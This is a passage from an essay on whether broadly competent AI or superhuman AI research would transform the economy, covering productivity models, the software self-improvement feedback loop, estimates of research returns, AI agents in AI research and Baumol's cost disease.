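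That answer doesn't cover the growth that came from extra capital. When a hospital replaces an old X-ray machine with a modern scanner, statisticians can count much of the improvement as extra capital, although somebody first had to invent the scanner. Over several decades, firms may keep investing only because new ideas lead to equipment worth buying. By Erdil and Barnett's figures, research explains half of total factor productivity growth. If we also attribute half of the investment that followed to research, its share of labour productivity growth rises from a fifth to about a half.

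Past figures may also be a poor guide because they come from research done by people. Few people can do the work, and a scientist takes nearly three decades to raise and train and can think hard for only a few hours a day. An AI without these limits might achieve what no increase in research budgets ever has.

A further objection, already raised, is that GDP leaves out much of what makes research valuable, such as longer lives. Barnett has replied that he and Erdil claimed only that automating research alone would raise *output* much less than automating the rest of labour. He doesn't think technical progress matters less than other kinds of value, and he points out that progress depends on ordinary work. A new drug needs builders, instrument makers, factory staff and delivery drivers as well as chemists.

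This reply makes the claim easier to defend but also narrower. Someone who cares mainly about lives saved could accept every figure in the essay and still think the AI researcher would matter more.

### Why average skill might be enough

The research group Convergence Analysis suggests that AI could plausibly become transformative once it does at least as well as the median skilled adult, the level that Google DeepMind's grid calls "competent." Other researchers have proposed a much higher bar, the automation of nearly all work. Convergence Analysis notes that the agricultural and industrial revolutions also happened because new tools took over existing tasks and changed which tasks were worth a person's time. Early steam engines, for example, pumped water out of mines, which people and horses could already do.

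An average AI worker could have a large effect because it is easy to copy. Training another accountant takes years, but a company with enough chips and electricity can start another copy of an AI accountant in moments. If AI increased the amount of labour tenfold, and each 1% increase in labour raised output by 0.6%, output would rise about fourfold. The percentage gain would probably shrink as labour grew, because the added workers would have to share the same machines and buildings. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that elasticity, ten times as much labour would make output about three times as large.

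In some kinds of work, adding workers can't make up for a lack of skill. A thousand average translators can translate a thousand documents at once, but a thousand average chess players would probably still lose to the world champion. The argument from cheap copies applies best to work that firms can divide into many separate pieces, which includes a lot of office work but much less of mathematics.

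Someone also has to direct the copies and check their work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, at the company that makes them. By August 2026, employees' agents worked about six hours for every hour the employees worked. Output per person had risen, but even staff in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many had started building tools to keep track of their agents.

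At this company, at least, copies of an AI are already plentiful and people's attention has become the bottleneck. Many copies of an AI with average skill will be much more useful if they can also notice and correct their own mistakes.

### A model of the economy to 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Anthropic Institute, 2026), Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues calculate how the spread of AI might affect the American economy by 2030. In their model, AI can affect the tasks of managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers, who make up about 62 per cent of employment, but can't directly affect the work of builders, cleaners, drivers and everyone else.

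The calculation begins with the share of work that AI can affect, how often people use it for that work, and how much more productive it makes each task. In the middle scenario, AI can affect 30 per cent of work by 2030 and people use it in 40 per cent of those cases, so AI plays a part in 12 per cent of all work. It makes that work 57 per cent more productive, or 0.45 on the logarithmic scale that the paper uses. Labour receives 60 per cent of national income, so the rise in total factor productivity is roughly:

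0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 per cent

This is the product rule from the previous section. GDP rises by more, 8.3 per cent, because the model also allows for people changing jobs and firms adding capital. When AI does a task alone instead of helping a person with it, computers take over the work and the person can do something else. By 2030, the economy in the middle scenario has 14 per cent more capital than it would have without AI, and nearly as many people at work.

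Unemployment rises because changing jobs takes time. As AI takes over office and professional tasks, employers want fewer people to do them. Wages in those jobs fall too slowly to keep everyone employed, so firms lay people off. Demand for other workers rises, but a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. The more drastic scenarios assume that changing jobs is harder and that AI creates fewer new tasks for people.

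| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | | |
| Share of work that AI can affect | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity on tasks done with AI | – | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| Share of AI use that replaces a person | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per task automated | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
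| **Results in 2030** | | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in office and professional jobs, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among office and professional workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment overall | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
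| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, AI makes the tasks it affects a little over twice as productive, which does not require it to be dramatically superhuman. Growth still reaches nearly eight times its normal rate, which is below the tenfold standard but would be unprecedented. The total paid to workers hardly changes, so nearly all of the extra income goes to the owners of capital.

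The following comparison of a broad AI with a narrow one is calculated from the same equations, using the middle scenario's settings but leaving out unemployment and new discoveries. A broad AI that takes part in 12 per cent of all work and makes it 57 per cent more productive raises GDP by 8.9 per cent. By the product rule, a narrow AI that takes part in only 2.7 per cent of work but makes it 7.4 times as productive would have the same effect on total factor productivity. In the full model, however, the narrow AI raises GDP by 3.4 per cent, and even infinite productivity at those tasks would raise it by only 4.7 per cent. The narrow AI frees fewer people for other jobs, and its extra output is worth less because the model treats tasks as complements.

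Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, which show what follows from their assumptions. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 per cent of work and that people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4 per cent of all work. That share would have to grow about twentyfold by 2030 to reach the extreme scenario. They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected. The typical respondent thought AI would be able to do a great deal by 2030 but that people would use it for only 40 per cent of what it could do. Those answers lead to roughly the results of the middle scenario.

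Some of the results depend heavily on how easily the economy can add capital. In the extreme scenario, scarce new capital leaves the average wage 9 per cent lower than it would have been without AI, while an unlimited supply leaves it 30 per cent higher. If AI takes over a lot of work but saves little on each task, wages can fall while output grows.

In every scenario Korinek and colleagues model, new discoveries add well under 1 per cent to labour productivity by 2030. This fits Erdil and Barnett's view of research, but the model isn't a fair test of it. AI speeds up research in the model only because a richer economy has more to spend on research, and no discovery improves the AI itself. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of this effect a likely lower bound. Their baseline without AI supports Erdil and Barnett's critics, because output per worker in it grows exactly as fast as the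 stock of ideas. The model can therefore show how much moderate competence might achieve in a few years, but it can't compare that with what AI aimed at research might achieve.

### What people use AI for today

So far, people use AI for programming far more than for anything else. If its value lies in ordinary work, they should be using it for many kinds of job. Anthropic's Economic Index reports track how people use its Claude models (Anthropic, 2026). In the June 2026 edition, computing and mathematical work accounted for roughly 30 per cent of use, although only 4 per cent of American workers have such jobs. Management tasks made up 4 per cent of sessions, compared with 7 per cent of employment. Construction, transport and food service also had smaller shares of use than of employment.

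Coding is less dominant outside tools made for programmers. In Claude's chat service and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, code and other technical work made up about a sixth of what people asked for. Explanations made up 17 per cent, documents and reports 15 per cent, and personal or practical guidance 11 per cent. About a third of weekday conversations were unrelated to work or study.

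Use may be broadening, but the evidence is mixed. In the January edition, Anthropic counted more than 3,000 different work tasks, yet the ten most common made up 24 per cent of conversations, slightly more than in the previous report. By June, the newest users' tasks came from lower-paid jobs than early users' tasks had, as the broad view would predict.

Korinek and colleagues use a related measure, which estimates the share of working time in each occupation that goes on tasks people already do with Claude. Tasks where Claude only assists count at half weight. The average is 22 per cent for office and professional jobs and 1 per cent for all others. Firms have adopted AI more slowly than these figures might suggest. In late 2025, 18 per cent of American firms used AI, according to census surveys that the paper cites.

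Anthropic's revenue also points towards coding, though less directly. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that most of the company's income comes from businesses that pay according to how much they use its models, and that its early focus on coding helped to attract them. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each person who uses the business version of Claude for anything other than coding. Meanwhile, 11,900 customers each bring in more than $100,000.

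Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) found in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* that five customers provided a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. This does not show what share of revenue comes from coding, and a large customer might be building Claude into products for many kinds of work. But it looks more like intensive use by a few businesses than widespread use for routine office work. Anthropic is also only one company, and because it specialised in coding early, coding probably makes up a larger share of its business than of all AI use.

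Coding is hard to place in either profile because it is the work of a small group of occupations, but a program can do part of almost any job. One sales representative at Anthropic used AI to build a custom dashboard and a deal-tracking system in three to four hours, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Non-technical staff there went from two coding-agent sessions a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026. An AI that only writes code could therefore spread through the economy as a broad one would, as long as workers know what to ask for.

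The gains at Anthropic have been broad but very uneven. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the number of code changes per engineer rose about 5.1 times and contracts processed per legal employee 3.1 times. Deals per salesperson rose 1.7 times, while hires per recruiter and invoices per accounts clerk rose 1.4 times. AI may not have caused all of this, because the company was growing extremely fast and its sales staff might have closed more deals anyway. The evidence is firmer for code, where a comparison of 192 engineers who took up coding agents with 74 who didn't found that output rose sharply among those who did.

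An early lead for coding is consistent with the case for broad competence, because new technologies usually begin with a few tasks in a few places before they spread, as Anthropic noted in September 2025. A better test is whether other work catches up as the models improve. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion. Growth slowed to about 45 per cent in the third quarter, when revenue reached a reported $16.8 billion. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for its coding agent and other products is close to saturation. If Erdil and Barnett are right, automating ordinary work should bring in far more money than coding has, and AI companies that have promised hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power will need that money.

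## The case for superhuman research ability, above all in AI research

A nurse can treat only one patient at a time, but a good idea can help any number of people at once. In the 1960s, doctors worked out that a drink of clean water, sugar and salt in the right proportions could keep most cholera patients alive. Anyone who knows the recipe can use it without leaving less of it for others. An AI that found one more recipe like this might be worth far more than an AI that did the work of a thousand nurses.

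For this reason, people who expect a narrow AI to be transformative usually have research in mind. They can accept that research explains a fairly small share of past growth without giving up this view, because people did all of that research.

AI research has the further advantage that, if AI takes it over, each improvement could help to produce the next. Better AI software makes the AI systems doing the research more capable, or lets a company run more of them. By contrast, a better cholera treatment doesn't make doctors any better at finding treatments.

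### Automating science

In 2021, Karnofsky, who wrote the standard definition of transformative AI, named this route PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". PASTA is AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. It could be one system or many working together.

Part of his argument comes from economic history. For thousands of years, a larger population had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported a larger population, so growth slowly accelerated. This process weakened when people began to have fewer children as they got richer. AI could restore it, since a company that earns more money can buy more chips and run more AI researchers on them.

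Even a brilliant researcher has to choose which questions to work on. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models this choice with two kinds of knowledge worker. Routine workers apply existing knowledge and are sometimes wrong. Geniuses create new knowledge, which gets harder the further a question is from what people already know. When geniuses are scarce in this model, they work mainly on questions at the edge of a field rather than questions halfway between two known answers.

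Suppose doctors know the right dose of a drug for a child who weighs 20 kilograms and an adult who weighs 80. An ordinary doctor can make a reasonable guess for a patient who weighs 50. She has much less evidence about the dose for a premature baby who weighs one kilogram, so a brilliant pharmacologist would do more good by studying the baby than the 50-kilogram patient.

In the short run, AI geniuses would shift human geniuses to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where humans have the greatest advantage over AI. In the long run, routine workers may lose all their work if AI becomes nearly as efficient as human geniuses. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, calls the evidence on such displacement mixed, although payroll data show fewer young people in the jobs most exposed to AI.

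In this model, an AI that only fills the gaps between known answers competes mostly with routine workers. To add what a scarce human genius adds, it would have to work well with little existing knowledge to guide it.

### The software feedback loop

Suppose an AI company has enough chips to run 10,000 AI researchers. After six months, they have made the company's software twice as efficient, so each researcher needs half as much computing power. The same chips can now run 20,000 AI researchers, who start working on doubling the efficiency again.

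The pace after that depends on how much harder the second doubling is. If it requires twice as much work as the first, it also takes six months, because twice as many researchers are doing it. If it requires three times as much work, it takes nine months, and progress slows down. If it requires only one and a half times as much, it takes four and a half months, and progress speeds up.

The return to software research, usually written *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research input doubles. With a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates only if *r* is greater than 1.

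Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out the loop with a formula that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

improvement in software per year = *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the efficiency of the software and *R* is the amount of research at the time. λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers helps, and is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as the software improves. The return *r* is λ/β.

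When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* and dividing by *A* gives the software's growth rate, which is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). The growth rate rises as the software improves only if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* is above 1.

The table gives doubling times calculated from this formula. It assumes that the first doubling takes six months and that the researchers don't duplicate one another's work (λ = 1).

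| Return to research, *r* | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 months | 12 months | 29 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 3.8 months | 2.1 months |
| 2.0 | 6 months | 1.5 months | 8 days |

After ten doublings, the software is about a thousand times as efficient as at the start. This takes a little over twelve years if *r* is 0.8 and about twenty months if *r* is 2. In reality, *r* would not stay constant, because software must eventually approach some limit to its efficiency.

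According to the formula, AI could take over every part of AI research and progress could still slow down, if improvements became harder to find faster than the number of AI researchers grew. An intelligence explosion therefore isn't guaranteed, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to one.

### Estimates of the return

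Researchers have estimated *r* from the history of software. Epoch AI's estimate for computer chess is about 0.8, which is too low for acceleration. Its estimates for several other kinds of software are above 1, but the margins of error are wide.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, used this work to argue in 2025 that a self-accelerating loop is plausible. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, then modelled its speed, using values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6 with a midpoint of 1.2. They thought the loop would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into one, but was unlikely to compress more than ten. Both Forethought papers draw heavily on Epoch AI's estimates, so they aren't independent evidence for a return above 1.

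Another method is to compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, fell to a third each year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort tripled each year. The return is the ratio of the two growth rates on a logarithmic scale, ln 3/ln 3, which is 1.

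Small changes in these figures move *r* to either side of that line. A 2026 estimate from Epoch AI, which covers every stage of building a model, puts software progress at tenfold a year. With the same growth in effort, *r* would be about 2.1. Gundlach and colleagues found that pretraining efficiency improved only 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, which would make *r* about 0.4 or 0.8.

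So far, people have improved software while their companies bought more chips every year, and nobody has yet observed the loop itself. The estimates therefore don't show what would happen if the number of researchers grew enormously and the number of chips did not.

### Whether computing power stops the loop

AI researchers need both ideas and the computing power to test them. Someone who thinks of a better way to train a model usually has to train several models to find out whether it works. OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

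Erdil and Barnett, who expect broad automation to matter more than research, consider this a strong reason to doubt the loop. They argue that if thinking and computing power were as hard to substitute for each other in AI research as labour and capital are in American manufacturing (an elasticity of 0.7), the loop would die out before software became ten times as efficient.

Suppose, for example, that thinking and experiments each account for half of the cost of research, and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.7. Unlimited AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would then raise total research effort only about fivefold. In one estimate, researchers' pay makes up roughly a third of the cost of developing a model. If thinking accounts for just a third of the cost of research, the limit is 2.6 times.

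The loop stops accelerating before it reaches that limit. At the start, each 1 per cent rise in the number of AI researchers raises research effort by half a per cent, so progress accelerates only if *r* is above 2. Forethought's midpoint of 1.2 would be too low. Each further 1 per cent rise adds less effort, so if *r* is 3, acceleration ends when the software is about five times as efficient as at the start.

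But the answer depends heavily on the elasticity. If it is 0.9 instead of 0.7, the same loop accelerates until software is about 500 times as efficient. If it is above 1 and *r* is high enough to start the acceleration, the shortage of chips never ends it.

Nobody has a reliable figure for AI research. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate one from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues judge the results inconclusive. One uncertainty is whether experiments have to grow along with the models in use. If they do, the chips that once ran a hundred useful experiments may soon run only ten. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

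Defenders of the loop reply that better software also reduces the computing power experiments need. If a company can train the same model with half the computing power, it can run twice as many experiments on the chips it already has. Better researchers might also choose more informative experiments, learn more from small models and make fewer mistakes that waste a week of computing. A factory worker can't double the speed of a lathe just by having better ideas, so an elasticity from manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research.

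Recent history offers them some support. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's stock of AI chips now grows about 3.3-fold a year. If both trends hold, those chips can run fewer full-size experiments each year, yet software has kept improving. Perhaps the growing number of researchers made up for the missing experiments, or small experiments were enough.

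OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that chips are scarce all the same. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company restricted work on its Astra model on 7 August because of possible cyber capabilities. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59 per cent. Researchers made up about 85 per cent of the drop by moving work to other models, so they evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

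A second computing problem concerns the finished model. Gundlach and colleagues found that many past improvements in software help large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. They suppose that a model's capability equals its training compute multiplied by either the compute or the quality of its algorithms, whichever is lower. If training compute stays at 100 units, capability can't exceed 10,000, even with perfect algorithms. AI researchers might then discover excellent methods that need more chips than anyone has.

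Past improvements may also have favoured large models because companies expected to build them. A company with a fixed number of chips would have more reason to look for methods that work at its existing scale, and AI researchers might find them.

The supply of chips can also grow, because better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect this wider loop to be slower than the software loop, because factories and data centres take time to build. It can also meet political resistance, such as the local opposition that led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

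### What AI already does in AI research

AI companies now use their own models for a large and fast-growing share of their research. Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February 2026. Claude leads work when it carries the work forward itself while people supervise. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people might have done the projects Claude led at least as quickly.

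Researchers at Anthropic have estimated that using Claude makes them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is probably too high. They also report that when decisions in AI research were compared, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time, while the Claude models of 2025 did so 50 per cent of the time.

So far, these gains have not dramatically sped up AI progress. In a system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, Anthropic said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. Part of the reason may be that people still have to check the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code.

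OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or release a system.

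By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day a person worked. The median researcher's agent use would have cost more than $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures measure how much work people hand to agents, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly warns against reading them as the number of researchers agents can replace. An agent might spend eight hours on something a person would have finished in one, or would not have bothered to do.

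The success rates are more informative. Between January and July, OpenAI's agents succeeded more often at tasks of several lengths, as judged by another AI system when it could determine the outcome. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what agents wrote. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since records began in January 2025, although they had far more computing power.

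AI agents are especially good at research problems where a computer can score the answer. When the task is to speed up a program or improve a small model's training, recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to do it, though the models often fail at complex debugging. Much of AI research can't be scored this way, such as deciding which question matters, what evidence would answer it and when to abandon a failed approach.

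In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of work. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how well people can control them, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables is given unfamiliar data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, extra money for chips and full web access. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if they were reviewing for the conference.

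They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. They had also started with sensible ideas, similar to those the human researchers first tried. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the ambitious ones within ten hours, and spent the rest of the time on weak negative results.

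The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and those systems found many of the faults that the human reviewers later identified. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Neither used even half of its budget for AI models, despite instructions to use what remained.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had done the work, and they had already spent months on their own answers, so they may have preferred their own approach. One experiment was repeated with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and produced similar failures, so the choice of model is less likely to explain the result. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, including Opus 5.

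It is also unclear how much the failures matter for the loop. If most progress in AI comes from trying thousands of small changes and keeping the ones that raise a score, agents may already have the most important skill. If progress depends on a few unusual ideas, agents lack the ability that *Genius on Demand* treats as most valuable when genius is scarce.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

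Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how close AI research is to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which better AI would keep speeding up progress even if companies added no more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

On the same training compute, a model needs software about 15 per cent more efficient to score one point higher. If the return to research is 1, the software improvement takes about 15 per cent more research effort. Each gain in capability can therefore pay for the next only if one extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. In the paper's terms, the condition is:

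return to research × rise in research effort per point × 6.5 > 1

The 6.5 comes from the historical relation between computing power and scores on the index. At that value, doubling a model's training compute or the efficiency of its software adds about 4.5 points.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If AI went from making no difference to Anthropic's researchers to making them four times as productive over roughly that range, each point raised their productivity by about 9 per cent. If the gain was only twofold, each point raised it by about 4 per cent. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

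The threshold is also uncertain, because it uses Epoch AI's older estimate that software efficiency triples each year. Using the newer estimate of tenfold and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, so a gain of 9 per cent per point would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop probably does not sustain itself yet but is getting stronger. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over past models may understate what the next one adds.

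The self-improvement loop could start before progress visibly accelerates. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder, and expresses the result as a reproduction number like those used for epidemics. When the number is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. This growth can begin well before anyone notices, as when a disease has infected only a few people. AI can also improve quickly while the number is below 1, for example because companies are buying more chips.

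Expert forecasts leave considerable room for either outcome. In a small METR study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, gave 8 per cent. The question was about effective compute, which combines growth in training compute with improvements in software. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could build its own successor without help.

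The loop might also speed up only for a while. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power that process needs to zero, training will still need half as much as before. Further acceleration would require AI to improve the other process too.

A self-sustaining loop in AI research could leave most of the economy unchanged. The loop needs AI to get better only at improving AI, which Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow capability. They think rapid progress is most likely in areas where computers can check the answers, such as software, mathematics and games. An AI could become superhuman in all of these and still be poor at running a hospital ward, because there is much less data on how to do that well and no quick way to test a new approach. But a narrow AI researcher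 might discover how to build models that learn a new job from a few examples, as people do, and those models would be broad.

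## The case that tasks still done by people set the pace

Some economists expect neither a broad AI nor a narrow one to bring tenfold growth while people still do important tasks, because those tasks limit how much the rest of the economy can produce. For example, a hospital could have free software, AI clerks and a new drug discovered by AI every week, and it would still need somebody to lift patients out of bed.

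### Baumol's cost disease

A barber today gives about as many haircuts a day as a barber did in 1950, while a television factory worker makes many more sets. Barbers' pay has risen anyway, because barbers would otherwise leave for better-paid jobs. Haircuts have therefore become expensive compared with televisions. A family with two televisions won't buy twenty more just because they are cheap, so it spends more of its money on haircuts and other things that are hard to produce more efficiently.

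The share of spending tends to shift from industries that improve quickly to those that improve slowly. William Baumol described this pattern in 1967, and economists call it Baumol's cost disease. Farming, for example, has become far more productive, and its share of the economy has fallen towards zero. The economy's growth rate is roughly the average of its industries' growth rates, weighted by spending, so it drifts towards the rate of the slow ones.

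Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, built the cost disease into a model of automation. (The two Joneses are Benjamin and Charles.) Every task in their model needs a worker until a machine can do it, and the tasks are complements. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, income divides between machines and workers as follows:

machines' share ÷ workers' share = (tasks machines do ÷ tasks people do)² ÷ machinery per worker

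Suppose machines do half of the tasks, there are two units of machinery per worker, and a third of all income goes to the owners of machines. If the amount of machinery quadruples but machines take over no new tasks, the owners' share falls to a ninth. Output rises by only a third, and even unlimited machinery would raise it by only half. If machinery quadruples and machines also go from doing half of the tasks to doing two thirds, output rises to 2.25 times its original level and the owners' share stays at a third.

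Adding more machines lowers the machines' share of income, while automating new tasks raises it, and Aghion and colleagues show that these two effects can balance. If machines take over the same fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, the economy can grow at a steady rate, with about a third of income going to machines even when people do hardly any of the tasks. This would explain why machines transformed one industry after another in the twentieth century without changing the growth rate much.

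### Automation since 1950

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti tried to measure how much of past growth came from automation. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a March draft that they mark as preliminary, divide the growth of total factor productivity into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + machines' share of income × machines' lead

The baseline is growth from people getting better at their tasks and from other sources such as higher quality. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people, in percentage points a year.

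Official statistics don't record when machines took over each task, so Jones and Tonetti used estimates from ChatGPT. For the motor industry, they asked it to list 100 essential tasks, such as assembling engines, that people could do in principle and that existed both in 1950 and today. They then asked how far machines had taken over each task by 1957, 1967 and so on up to 2017, and averaged the answers. By this method, they estimated that machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. In an average year, machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the tasks that people still did.

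When machines take over a task, workers can concentrate on the tasks that remain, so more of those get done. With an elasticity of 0.3, the figure Jones and Tonetti prefer, this effect added about 2.4 percentage points a year to the growth of workers' measured efficiency. That efficiency grew by only 2.3 per cent a year, which leaves a baseline of about −0.1, meaning that people hardly improved at the tasks they kept. Jones and Tonetti find this plausible because a graduate today is probably not much better at writing an essay without a computer than a graduate was in 1950.

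Total factor productivity nevertheless grew by 1.2 per cent a year, and machines received 35 per cent of income on average. For both to be true, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving at that rate but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. The economy would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023. An office in that economy might have a very fast calculator, but it would still employ typists, filing clerks and a switchboard operator.

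This favours automating more tasks over improving machines on a fixed set of tasks. Performance still mattered, because automating a task is worth little unless the machine then keeps getting better. But fast improvement had a much larger effect when it extended to new tasks. Many different machines, including combine harvesters and welding robots, took over these tasks, so the result supports wide automation rather than any single general-purpose system.

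The 87 per cent figure is much less certain than the general pattern. It falls to 57 per cent with an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134 per cent with an elasticity of 0.5, which would mean that productivity fell. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum for the machines' lead drops from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. Their January draft put the loss at essentially all productivity growth and called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation, although it may define the contribution differently.

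The share of American business income that goes to computers and related technology rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 per cent. Computing power grew enormously over the same period, but its price fell faster than its use increased, as the cost disease would predict for a technology that improves very quickly alongside tasks that don't.

### Infinitely productive software

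Jones and Tonetti also consider an extreme case of superhuman performance. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP. If AI made it infinitely productive at everything it does today, GDP would be multiplied by:

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here *s* is the share of GDP that goes to the improved tasks, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. Jones and Tonetti make the same calculation for all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do from home on a computer. They assume this work earns half of all labour income, or a third of GDP.

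| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in GDP from infinitely productive software | Rise in GDP from infinitely productive cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, perfect software raises GDP by less than 1 per cent, and perfect cognitive work raises it by less than a fifth.

The calculation for cognitive work is probably too pessimistic, because it leaves the displaced office workers idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same equations would give a rise in GDP of nearly 50 per cent at an elasticity of 0.3. (Benjamin Jones's formula for research gives larger gains for a similar reason, since it lets a laboratory spend its savings elsewhere.) For software, redeployment makes little difference because there are few people and machines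 to move, and GDP would rise by only about 3 per cent even if all of them were redeployed.

The example of infinitely good software also holds fixed the set of tasks that software does. A program that learned to run a warehouse or diagnose a rash would take over new tasks, which is a gain in breadth. The example is therefore a strong objection to the idea that superhuman coding alone would transform the economy, but a much weaker one to the software feedback loop, whose defenders expect it to produce AI that can do other work.

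People would also still have to decide what to use the software for. Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers invert matrices quickly, but people choose which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

### Bottlenecks after the research is done

A research AI might escape this limit, because a discovery can improve industries that the AI never works in. But Benjamin Jones argues that research faces a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back progress within each field and slow fields hold back the whole economy.

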